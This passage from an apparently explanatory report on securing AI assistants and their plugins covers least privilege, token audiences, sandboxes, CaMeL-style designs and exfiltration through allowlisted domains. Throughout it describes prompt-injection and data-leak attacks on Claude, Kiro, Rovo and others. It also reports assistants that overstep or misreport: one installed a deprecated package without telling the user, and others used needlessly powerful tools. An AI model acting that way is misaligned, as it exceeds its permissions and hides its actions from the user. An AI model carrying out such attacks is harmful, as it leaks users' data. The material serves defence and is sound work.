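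The 98% figure covers only sessions in which an abandoned plugin came up, so it doesn't show how often assistants suggest one. The pattern appeared in several clients and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The abandoned packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads by people and automated systems since July 2025, though downloads overstate the number of users.

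Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old samples. The worst, in a plugin that controls a web browser, could let an attacker use prompt injection to run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers replied that they had archived the plugin in May 2025 and would not fix it, but would consider marking the package as deprecated. As of early November, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

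A deprecation warning may not stop an assistant from installing a package. In one session, the assistant looked up the package, learned that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that clients could refuse abandoned plugins, but that this would work only if every client did it. Updating the models' knowledge would also help, though Cohen thinks the cost makes it unlikely.

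Without waiting for either fix, a company can block assistants from installing anything that isn't on its approved list, so that installation fails if the model suggests an outdated plugin. The owner of each approved plugin should also check every few months that somebody still maintains it. Ordinary security tools may not detect abandoned plugins. Glow Labs' abandoned plugins didn't appear in the project files that dependency scanners read, and the four flaws had no entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

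## Limiting which files the assistant and each plugin can reach

A plugin can become malicious after the company has approved it, and a hash won't reveal the change if the plugin's code runs on its vendor's server. The company therefore also has to limit what a compromised plugin could obtain. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege in 1975. Hegelich and colleagues quote their statement that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access to be available only if somebody granted it, so that "the default situation is lack of access". If files are open by default, any file that somebody forgets to restrict stays open.

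Organisations rarely limit permissions to those that are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Unused permissions are easy to ignore because they cause no trouble in ordinary work. They matter more for an assistant because outsiders might get it to use them through the text it reads.

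### Finding every credential and what it opens

The first step is to list every credential that the client and its plugins can use. In the invented company, these are the search plugin's credential for the document store and the tokens for search and mail. A real list is usually longer. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, an article from the access-control vendor Permit.io, points out that teams tend to count only the credentials they deliberately gave an assistant and overlook command-line programs that are already logged in, open browser sessions, and plugins that hold credentials for other services.

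The next step is to find out what each credential gives access to, which may not be clear from its name. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token whose scope is called "repo". The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two tools, both read-only. In a reported attack on this kind of set-up, an instruction planted in a public repository led an assistant to publish the contents of private ones. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

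A more reliable method is to log in with the credential and see what it opens. For the search plugin, this would show whether the credential opens 50,000 files or 8,000. The mail token needs the same check. The mail plugin only has to send mail, but a token that can also read old mail would open every attachment in it. If the search plugin keeps its own index of the files' text, the reviewer should count that text as reachable too, because a compromised plugin could read it regardless of the document store's permissions.

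The company can then remove the credentials that no task uses. If it is unclear whether a task needs a permission, the company can remove the permission and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for the instruction files that coding assistants read. The software removes one requested permission at a time, reruns the task in a sandbox, and flags the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes the tests. The method covers only the tasks somebody thought to test, so a permission that the company needs once a year would probably look unnecessary.

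Testing permissions one at a time can also mislead when two permissions can replace each other. Each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but the task fails if the company removes both. A reviewer can avoid this by leaving each unnecessary permission off before testing the next one, although which permissions remain then depends on the order of the tests.

For some operations in its services, Google lets developers choose among several permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) draws on Google's tables of the permissions for every operation in 517 of its programming interfaces. Where Google lists several permissions for one operation, any one of them is enough. A company should then pick the one that exposes the least confidential material.

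### From 50,000 files to 10

The company can give the search plugin four different levels of access to the document store.

| Access | Files within reach | Reduction from the row above | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service account for all staff | 50,000 | None | The plugin's own code must keep each employee's files separate |
| The engineer's own permissions | 8,000 | 84% | A separate login for each employee |
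| The project folder | 200 | 97.5% | Questions about other projects fail, and somebody must maintain the folder |
| Ten named files | 10 | 95% | Somebody must choose the files for every task |

The three reductions multiply, leaving

50,000 × 0.16 × 0.025 × 0.05 = 10 files,

or 0.02% of the original number.

Replacing the shared account with the engineer's own permissions removes 42,000 files from reach, and the engineer notices almost no difference because those files were never open to them. The company has to set up a login for each employee, and the document store has to support it. In return, an error in the plugin's code no longer shows one employee another's files. Nearly every company should take this step. Its benefit depends on the engineer's permissions being sensible, and employees who have changed roles several times may still have access from all of them.

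Restricting the plugin to the project folder puts another 7,800 files out of its reach. The engineer will notice this restriction because the assistant can no longer check, for example, whether an earlier project used the same supplier. Somebody also has to keep the folder complete and keep unrelated files out of it. If a colleague saves a salary spreadsheet there by mistake, the assistant can read it, even though nobody has changed a permission.

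Naming individual files removes only 190 more, but one of them might be the contract. Some files are more sensitive than others, so this last step can be valuable even though it removes relatively few. It also takes by far the most work, since an engineer who does five such tasks a day would have to pick out 50 files. And an assistant that can search only the files somebody has already found isn't much use for searching. For most companies, folder access is probably the best default, with per-file access for folders that contain contracts or personal data.

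The company can also limit what the plugin may do with the files. The pipe check only requires reading them, so the credential shouldn't allow the plugin to change or delete anything. This prevents damage to the files but not leaks, because a plugin only needs to read a file to leak it. Limiting how much of each file the plugin returns does more to prevent leaks. Surapani and colleagues recommend restricting the output that reaches the model and removing sensitive fields from it. For the pipe check, the plugin could return the table of diameters without the prices beside it.

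Access should also expire. If each day's task requires 10 new files from the folder and nobody withdraws the old permissions, the assistant would have access to all 200 files after 20 working days. Passages that the model has already read stay in the conversation even after the permission ends, so the engineer should start a new conversation for each task.

These limits protect more files when the document store enforces them than when the client does. Suppose the client restricts every search to the project folder, which holds 200 files, but the search plugin's credential opens 8,000. A compromised search plugin could ignore the client and read all 8,000. A compromised converter could reach at most 200, because it has to work through the model and the client. If the document store enforces the folder limit, neither plugin can reach more than 200.

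### Tokens and the service each one is for

An access token carries scopes, which define what its holder may do. Scopes often cover a kind of action without limiting what it may be applied to. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a payment service. OAuth, the login standard on which MCP's authorization rules are based, lets a user permit transfers in general, but not just a transfer of $100 to Bob. A document store may similarly offer a scope for reading files but no way to specify which ones. The company would then have to create an account that can open only the project folder and issue the token for that account.

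Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when a task first needs them. However, each new request should also include the scopes the client requested before, so the client's access tends to grow until the token expires or somebody revokes it. If a plugin doesn't indicate which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the plugin supports. The rationale is that the user and the login service can decide what to grant, but a user in the middle of a task may approve the whole list.

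A token also has an audience field, which names the service that should accept it. The invented company might use one login service for the search plugin, the mail plugin and the payroll system. Each of them should reject a token that names one of the others. Otherwise, a compromised mail plugin could use the token it receives from the client to search for files. According to PolicyLayer's *Token Mis-redemption Across MCP Servers*, MCP introduced a way in June 2025 for clients to name the intended plugin when they request a token, and the November 2025 revision made it mandatory.

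MCP bans forwarding the client's token for similar reasons. If the search plugin passed that token on, the document store might trust it without identifying which program had sent it, and the store's logs could record the wrong program. If the client could use the same token directly with the store, it could bypass any checks in the search plugin, such as a limit on the number of requests. Because the token would work in both places, anyone who stole it from one could use it at the other. The search plugin instead uses a separate credential, which takes more work to set up but can allow much less access.

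Writing these rules into the standard doesn't ensure that plugins follow them. On 20 October 2026 the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript kit, which developers use to build plugins and clients. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), a German article, explains that the kit had not checked the audience field. If a login service issued tokens for several services, a plugin built with the kit could accept a valid token meant for any of them.

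The fault affected versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the older kit and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer one. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 added the check but left it off by default. After updating, the developer still has to tell the kit which audience to expect and change the plugin's verification code to pass the token's audience to the kit. If the developer makes only the first change, the plugin refuses every request, which somebody will soon notice. If the developer makes neither, the plugin works normally but remains vulnerable, and a reviewer who checks only the version number would miss this. The reliable test is to present a token meant for another service and confirm that the plugin refuses it.

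Another of the five advisories concerned plugins that served several clients through one shared connection object, a design used in the kit's own examples. These plugins could send one client's results to another. The updated kit blocks this sharing, so an affected plugin stops working until its developer fixes it. This is less convenient than the optional audience check but safer, because nobody can overlook it. Neither fault affected plugins that run locally and communicate with the client over standard input and output.

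Checking a token's audience field helps only if the field is specific enough. *PT-2026-25775* (Positive Technologies, 2026) describes a fault in FastMCP, another framework for building plugins. Before version 2.14.2, FastMCP issued tokens for a general address rather than a particular plugin. An attacker could set up a malicious plugin to steal credentials for legitimate plugins that shared its login service.

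### Confining plugins that run on the user's machine

A narrow token doesn't restrict a local plugin that can read the engineer's disk directly. The MCP guidance therefore recommends that clients start local plugins in a sandbox with very little access to files or the network, and let the user grant access to particular folders. A local search plugin might need only a connection to the document store.

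A sandbox and a narrow credential protect against different things. Even in a perfect sandbox, the search plugin can still read 8,000 files if its token opens them. The company needs both for any local plugin that holds a credential.

Strict confinement can make an assistant less useful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding assistants 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under two increasingly strict policies. The stricter policy allowed connections only to approved addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under this policy, the assistants' success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. The researchers found that seven of the tasks were impossible under these restrictions.

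A single restriction can cause most of the drop in an assistant's success rate. Running as an ordinary user instead of an administrator reduced the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 71.9% to 56.6%, and adding all the other restrictions reduced it only to 53.9%. Programming tasks often involve installing software, so an assistant that only reads documents would probably lose much less. The assistants also learned of the restrictions only when their actions failed.

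The additional failures under the strict policy were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions, and the assistants rarely stopped early. In document search, an assistant that can't open the current specification might similarly answer from an old one instead of stopping. The client should therefore tell the engineer when the store has refused a file, so that they know the answer may be incomplete.

### Binding permission to the file itself

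Sandbox rules and approval windows usually identify a file by its name, which isn't always safe. A file called "notes" may be a link to another file that contains passwords. If the software checks the name and the operating system then follows the link, the assistant receives the password file even though the user approved "notes".

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, October 2026) proposed a system for coding assistants that ties each permission to the file itself, somewhat as a capability does. The assistant runs in a sandbox and can't open the user's files or connect to the network. It sends each request to a trusted program called a broker, which follows any links to find the actual file and then decides whether to allow the request. When the broker opens the file, it checks that the file is still the one it found. If a person has to approve the request, the approval window shows the actual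 file. The approval works only once and expires after ten minutes.

Commey tested the prototype with 74 scripted attacks, 46 ordinary operations and seven longer workflows, and compared it with two simpler designs.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 of 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| The same list plus a sandbox for commands | 56 of 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
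| Commey's broker and sandbox | 2 of 74 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The broker held another 14 attacks for human review, so as many as 16 could succeed if the reviewer approved them all. In both attacks that succeeded outright, the assistant sent a disguised secret to an address that the policy allowed, which a limit on file access can't prevent. The failed workflows involved starting additional programs, setting up a separate Python environment, or using a form of a command that the prototype doesn't support. The broker added about four milliseconds to a simple request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

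These results are encouraging but preliminary. Commey designed both the defence and the attacks, ran them on a single small project, and built the prototype only for macOS. The sandbox in the middle row imitates commercial products but isn't one. Commey also found and fixed eight flaws while building and reviewing the system. Seven of them involved confusing names with objects, the problem the system was meant to solve. Other flaws likely remain.

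A company can apply the same idea to a document store without building a broker. Many stores give each document a permanent identifier, and a per-file permission should refer to that instead of the file's name or location. Then, if somebody replaces "Supplier specification" with another file of the same name, the assistant doesn't gain access to the new file. The identifier doesn't protect against changes inside the document, so if a colleague pastes part of the contract into the specification, the assistant can read it.

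### Keeping the assistant away from its own settings

The client stores its list of plugins, its permitted folders and its approval rules in settings files. If the assistant can edit those files, an attacker who can influence the model may be able to remove the limits. Researchers found several such flaws in Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in assistant.

The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports a flaw in Amazon's Kiro editor that the security company Mindgard discovered. An attacker who controlled the files in a project could get Kiro to read sensitive information on the user's machine and write it into the editor's settings. Another feature of the editor then acted on those settings and sent the information to an outside server. The attack required the user to open the project in a particular way and send the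 assistant a message, which could be about anything. Amazon fixed the flaw in an update on 15 January 2026, and the details became public in August.

Two similar flaws in Kiro came to light in the meantime. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) disclosed that Kiro's file-writing tool could change settings that the editor acts on automatically, which could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine until version 0.11 fixed the flaw. In July, the security firms Kodem Security and Intezer showed that Kiro could add a plugin of an attacker's choice to its own configuration and start it without asking the user. Smith's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* reports that the attack was a controlled demonstration and that the researchers confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130.

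The July flaw would have made a company's list of approved plugins worthless, because the assistant could add to the list. An ordinary sandbox may not prevent this either. Eight of Commey's attacks planted a file for another program to use later, and all eight succeeded against both of the simpler designs. The company should therefore store the assistant's settings where the assistant's account can't write to them, and let only an administrator change them through a separate program. Engineers could then no longer ask the assistant to install a plugin, which is a small inconvenience and arguably an advantage.

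### Testing that refusals work

Once the limits are in place, somebody should try to break each one. Using the search plugin's credential, they should try to open a harmless test file outside the project folder, change a file inside it, and use an expired permission. They should also search for a file whose permission they have just withdrawn, because the plugin's index may be out of date. Checking the document store alone isn't enough, because in RoyChowdhury and colleagues' tests of Copilot, deleted text stayed available for almost three minutes.

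In a test of file permissions, the document store or the client should refuse the request. If the file stays closed only because the model didn't request it, the test hasn't checked the permissions. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models respect authorization rules in a fictional consultancy, supports using software outside the model to block every request that a program can identify as unauthorized.

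The tests should also include ordinary work, since a system that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the number of attacks prevented. If wrongful refusals are too frequent, staff will ask for broader access and probably get it.

### When nobody knows which files a task needs

People often don't know which files a task needs until they have started it, so the 10 files in the earlier calculation can't always be chosen in advance. The engineer may start with the supplier's data sheet and the company's specification, then discover that the specification refers to a standard in another project's folder.

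*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an assistant's permissions with a phone app's. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. The right permissions for an assistant depend on what the user asks in ordinary language, and they change when the user asks a follow-up question. Starting a new conversation at that point is the secure choice, but the assistant loses what it has learned. If the conversation continues, untrusted text from the first task may influence what the assistant requests for the second.

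One way to limit access is to predict which permissions each request needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 requests from a fictional company with six departments. The test covered 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, and gave the riskier ones more weight. Limiting each assistant to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that predicted what each request needed raised this to 84.4%.

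The predictions were often wrong, however. The table shows the results of two models on the 100 requests that Noyan kept for testing.

| Model | Requests missing a permission they needed | Requests given a permission they didn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for this purpose | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a few examples | 11% | 42% |

Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of requests, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be correct on average. Neither model met both conditions at any setting tested. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the system's performance, because it counts permissions that the system removed by mistake. Choosing among 15 kinds of permission is much easier than choosing 10 files out of 200, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model could make the per-file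 choice.

An attacker may also be able to influence the prediction. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated request could lead such a system to grant more permissions than the user intended. In the invented company, the model that predicts permissions should therefore receive only the engineer's own words and make its prediction before any text from the converter enters the conversation.

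Another response is to give the assistant little access at first and let it request more. This leaves the user with the difficult job of judging each request. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding assistant. Most of those requests may well have been reasonable, but people who approve almost every request may stop reading them.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that relies less on such approvals. The assistant can borrow additional access for a limited time, within bounds that its owner has set, and each loan uses up part of a budget. The price rises as the assistant approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If a conversation already involves k of those three, the price is multiplied by

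s = 3 / (3 − k).

The multiplier starts at 1 and rises to 1.5 when the assistant has one of the three kinds of access and to 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third. It also records which kinds the assistant has had earlier in the conversation, because text the model read then may still be in its context.

Under this rule, the invented company's assistant could not open any confidential file in a conversation that includes the remote converter. The converter accounts for two of the three by itself, because its vendor writes text that the model reads and receives what the model sends. The engineer would have to convert the units in a separate conversation or use a converter that the company wrote and runs itself. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they describe its effectiveness as an open question.

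Developers can also train models to use less access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for staying within what the task requires. According to *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the training reduced such errors from 4.56% to 0.79% in a small, 4-billion-parameter model. This should help with accidental overreach, but it is a weaker safeguard against a compromised plugin, whose owner is trying to make the model do more than the task requires.

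A company that doesn't want to wait for better methods can separate finding files from reading them. An ordinary search program, with no language model, could show the engineer the titles of matching files from the 8,000 they may open. The engineer selects the relevant ones, and the store gives the assistant temporary access to only those. This adds a step to every task, and the engineer may overlook a document that matters. If the assistant then finds a reference to a standard it wasn't given, it can ask for that document by name. The engineer can judge that request much more easily than a request for a whole folder.

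## Controlling what passes between plugins and what leaves the system

Even if the assistant can open only the 10 files the pipe check needs, one of them may be the supplier's contract, which the converter's vendor shouldn't receive. File permissions don't control where text goes after the assistant has read it, so the company also needs rules for what one plugin may pass to another and what may leave the system.

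### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three things an assistant must have before an outsider can use it to steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, even if the model follows every hostile instruction it reads. Parkinson and colleagues' pricing rule for permissions counts nearly the same three things.

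The invented company's assistant meets all three conditions during the pipe check.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The contract and the company's specification | The assistant has nothing to compare the diameters with |
| Untrusted content | The supplier's files; the converter's description and replies | The assistant can't read the data sheet it is supposed to check |
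| An exit | The converter, mail, web requests, images in the answer | The engineer has to convert units and send mail another way |

The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up. In his post, Willison lists 17 earlier cases, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub's official plugin, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route data could leave by. A company that combines plugins from several makers can't rely on this, because one maker's plugin may supply the private data while another's sends it out, and no single vendor controls every route.

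Willison is sceptical of "guardrail" products that try to recognise attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks lets one in 20 through, and an attacker can keep trying.

The three conditions describe only leaks that an outsider causes through the model. Files can also leak without any hostile text. The postmark-mcp plugin copied mail with its own code, and an assistant can misunderstand the engineer and attach the wrong file.

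### Separate sessions for untrusted plugins

The simplest way to break up the combination is to use separate sessions, each with its own plugins and conversation. In one session, the engineer has only the document search plugin and asks for the supplier's diameters. In another, the engineer types in the numbers to convert them. This second session has the converter but no access to files, so the model that reads the converter's text can't leak them.

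The search session is safe only if it has no way to send data out, so web browsing has to be off and the chat window must not load images from the web. If the engineer wants to email the result, a third session can send text that the engineer has read and pasted in.

Sessions may also share more than users realise. Some assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations, which puts private data into a new session before the user types anything. In July 2026, Willison described a test in which Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer to a website. These details came from Claude's memory of past chats. A session for an untrusted plugin should therefore have memory switched off, and it shouldn't share a working folder with the session that reads files.

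The main drawback is having to copy numbers by hand, which takes seconds for one diameter but is tedious and error-prone for 300. A small program could do the copying instead, provided it passes only a number in each direction. The company would also write its own description of the converter, so none of the vendor's text reaches the model.

A numbers-only rule protects documents much better than it protects individual figures, because a number can carry only a little information. A four-digit number has 10,000 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits. A contract of 20,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes up 160,000 bits, so sending it at one number per call would take about 12,000 calls. Compression would reduce that, but a daily limit on calls would still make the theft slow and conspicuous. The contract price, however, might fit in a single call.

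### Labels that follow the data

Separate sessions give only coarse control, since everything in a session gets the same treatment. A finer method labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. The client checks the label before it carries out a tool call.

Let R(d) be the set of recipients who may have document d. Text that draws on several documents may go only to recipients who may have all of them:

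R(text) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ).

The client sends the text to recipient r only if r ∈ R(text). In the invented company, the supplier may receive its own data sheet but not the company's specification. The engineer's colleagues may receive both. A comparison that draws on both documents could therefore go to a colleague but not to the supplier.

The rule needs exceptions, because it would stop even a single diameter from reaching the converter. The company could, for example, let the converter receive one number from a supplier's data sheet. Each exception weakens the protection, so it should cover as little as possible.

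Labels stop being useful if one model reads everything, because all its output must then carry every label and could be sent to almost no one. To avoid this, ordinary software has to hold the documents and keep them separate.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They instead ask which restricted assistants could be both safe and useful, and describe six designs. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

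| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Affect the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each file and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own file |
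| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second model without tools reads untrusted text | Distort what the second model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model handles the results | Affect the first step, before the deletion |

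The map-reduce design suits document search well. To find the files that concern the supplier's pipes, the invented company could have a separate model read each of the 200 files in the project folder and answer yes or no. A hostile file could cause itself to be wrongly included, but not the contract, because the model that reads the hostile file doesn't judge any other file. However, one search would require 200 model calls.

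Fixing the assistant's plan in advance gives more flexibility but less protection. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

Information can still leak under a fixed plan when the recipient is the attacker. Suppose the supplier sends a letter with hidden instructions and the engineer asks the assistant to reply using the project files. The plan is correct and the supplier is the right recipient, but the letter can influence which information goes into the reply. A fixed plan therefore works best together with labels on the data, as in CaMeL.

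### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension, describes CaMeL's main parts. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan but doesn't read files or tool results. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and turns it into structured data but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, makes the tool calls and records the sources of each value.

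The interpreter attaches a label to each value. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, but the labels describe how the system may use data, whereas Hardy's capabilities work like keys. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that inspects the tool, its arguments and the arguments' sources. The function returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

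For the pipe check, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
sheet    = search("supplier data sheet")
inches   = extract_number(sheet, "outside diameter")
mm       = convert(inches)
spec     = search("company pipe specification")
required = extract_number(spec, "outside diameter in mm")
show_engineer(mm, required)
```

The interpreter fetches the data sheet, labels it, and gives it to the quarantined model. The model returns a number, which inherits the sheet's label. The converter's policy is checked before the third line runs. The input is a single number from a supplier's data sheet, which the company's exception covers, so the call goes ahead. The interpreter then gets the required diameter from the specification in the same way and shows the engineer both figures.

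If the converter's reply also contains a request for the contract, the request has no effect, because no line of the plan fetches the contract and the model that wrote the plan never receives the reply. At worst, the engineer sees strange text where a number should be.

The policy may still need to block a transfer if the plan itself is bad. The privileged model needs descriptions of the available tools, so a poisoned description could reach it unless the company writes or reviews them. Suppose one does, and the resulting plan passes the text of the contract to the converter. The interpreter fetches the contract, since the engineer may read it, and labels it with its permitted recipients. The policy then denies the call because the argument isn't a single number from a data sheet and the vendor isn't one of those recipients.

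This second defence works only if the policy is strict enough. *CaMeLoT* notes that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions even after an attacker has corrupted the plan. A policy that let the converter receive any text would have allowed this action.

CaMeL also decides whether to allow each call as it comes up, which makes some rules hard to express. For example, a company might require the assistant to eventually give back every temporary permission, but no single call breaks that rule. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events and what must eventually happen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of assistants that pass work to each other.

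### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

The usual benchmark for such systems is AgentDojo, in which an assistant does everyday tasks with simulated tools while some of the text it reads contains injected instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares three systems on 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks, including the developers' own system, SecureClaw, and Progent, an earlier system that checks tool calls against written rules.

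| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | 195 of 629 (31%) |
| Progent | At least 20 of 629 | 59 of 97 (61%) | 337 of 629 (54%) |
| SecureClaw | 20 fewer than Progent | 59 of 97 (61%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many ordinary tasks as the other two systems. SecureClaw, like ordinary assistants, lets the model look at each result before it chooses the next call. CaMeL's planner sets out the calls in advance, so in the invented company, for example, its plan couldn't follow a reference in the specification to a standard that the plan didn't already cover.

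The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL. SecureClaw's developers ran it and had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their set-up. Undefended models fail some tasks too, so CaMeL didn't cause all 68 failures.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) separates the effect of the policy check from that of the two-model design. With the check on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the number of tasks it completed fell sharply, and the check accounted for much of that drop. With the check off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when CaMeL ran on the model MiMo-v2.5, so keeping the planner away from untrusted text was not enough by itself.

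The same reruns exposed a weakness in the planning step. One task told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file requested, so whoever wrote the file regained control even though the model never read the file. When the policy check was on, it stopped this.

Newer defences may interfere less with the assistant's work. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for a system called RANDORI, which completed about as many tasks as an assistant with no defence. A company considering such a product should still ask how it performed against attacks that adapt to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests defences, including CaMeL, against such attacks.

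Some failures may be beyond all of these systems. In CaMeL's original evaluation, two injections succeeded. One was arguably a scoring error, because the assistant had quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as an attack. In the other, the user had told the assistant to act on a document, and the document determined a payment. CaMeL's developers consider that outside the system's scope. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, four independent systems were left with the same kinds of unsolved cases. If the engineer tells the assistant to do what the supplier's letter asks, a label can show that the instruction came from the supplier, but not whether the engineer would have agreed to it.

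For a task that recurs every week, a company may not need a model to write the plan. A programmer could write the six lines for the pipe check once and use a model only to extract the numbers. This gives up most of an assistant's flexibility but avoids most of the planning failures.

### Exits and lists of permitted destinations

A company that can't redesign its assistant can still control how data leaves it. Data can leave in the address of a web request that a tool makes, an image that the chat window loads, or a link that the user clicks. An allowlist names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. In the *Silent Egress* experiments, an allowlist stopped every leak, but it did not include the server the researchers used to collect the data. In practice, an attacker may be able to use a destination that is on the list.

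In October 2025, Johann Rehberger showed that Claude could leak a user's data through an approved domain. Claude could run code with limited network access, and Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* quotes a default setting that allowed only approved sources of software packages. But the permitted destinations also included Anthropic's API, where customers can store files. If a user opened a malicious document, Claude could upload the user's data to the API under the attacker's account, and the attacker could then collect it.

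SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that an attacker could extract up to 30 megabytes in one file, including the user's past conversations. Anthropic first closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published the finding, the company said such reports were in scope.

In January 2026, PromptArmor found that data could leak by the same route from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, which could read files in a folder on the user's computer. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that month that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the product to restrict access to files.

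Willison's notes on similar disclosures include three other products whose lists permitted an unsafe destination.

| Product | Destination on the list | Why it was unsafe | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain that had expired | Anyone could register it | Salesforce corrected the list and blocked links to untrusted domains |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A public service that records web requests | Anyone could open an account and read the records | Google listed such leaks as a known issue it was working on |
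| Superhuman, January 2026 | Google's domain for documents | Anyone can create a form there that stores what it receives | Superhuman issued a fix |

In each case the domain looked reasonable, or had been when somebody added it. Whoever maintains the list should therefore check who can receive data at each destination and remove unused entries. If outsiders can open accounts at a destination, the network filter has to check the account as well as the domain. One way is to route requests through a company server that adds the company's credential and rejects any other.

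Another safeguard restricts the exact addresses that the assistant may open. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open an address if the user had typed it or a search had returned it, but not one that Claude had composed itself. This blocks the common leak in which the model adds stolen text to an address. Paul's test bypassed this restriction because the tool could also open links on pages it had already read, and an attacker can choose those links. Anthropic removed the tool's permission to open them.

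### The Rovo and Copilot disclosures of 2026

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, can search the company's work tracker, Jira, and its document store, Confluence. Two security firms independently found that an attacker could use Rovo to take whatever the signed-in user could read, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in August.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a case in which the hostile text was in a file that the user gave to Rovo, and data left through a tool that opens web addresses. When an administrator switched off web search for the whole organisation, Rovo could no longer search but could still use that tool. PromptArmor told Atlassian in May and published on 5 August, when Rovo was still vulnerable. Three days later, The Hacker News could find no confirmed fix.

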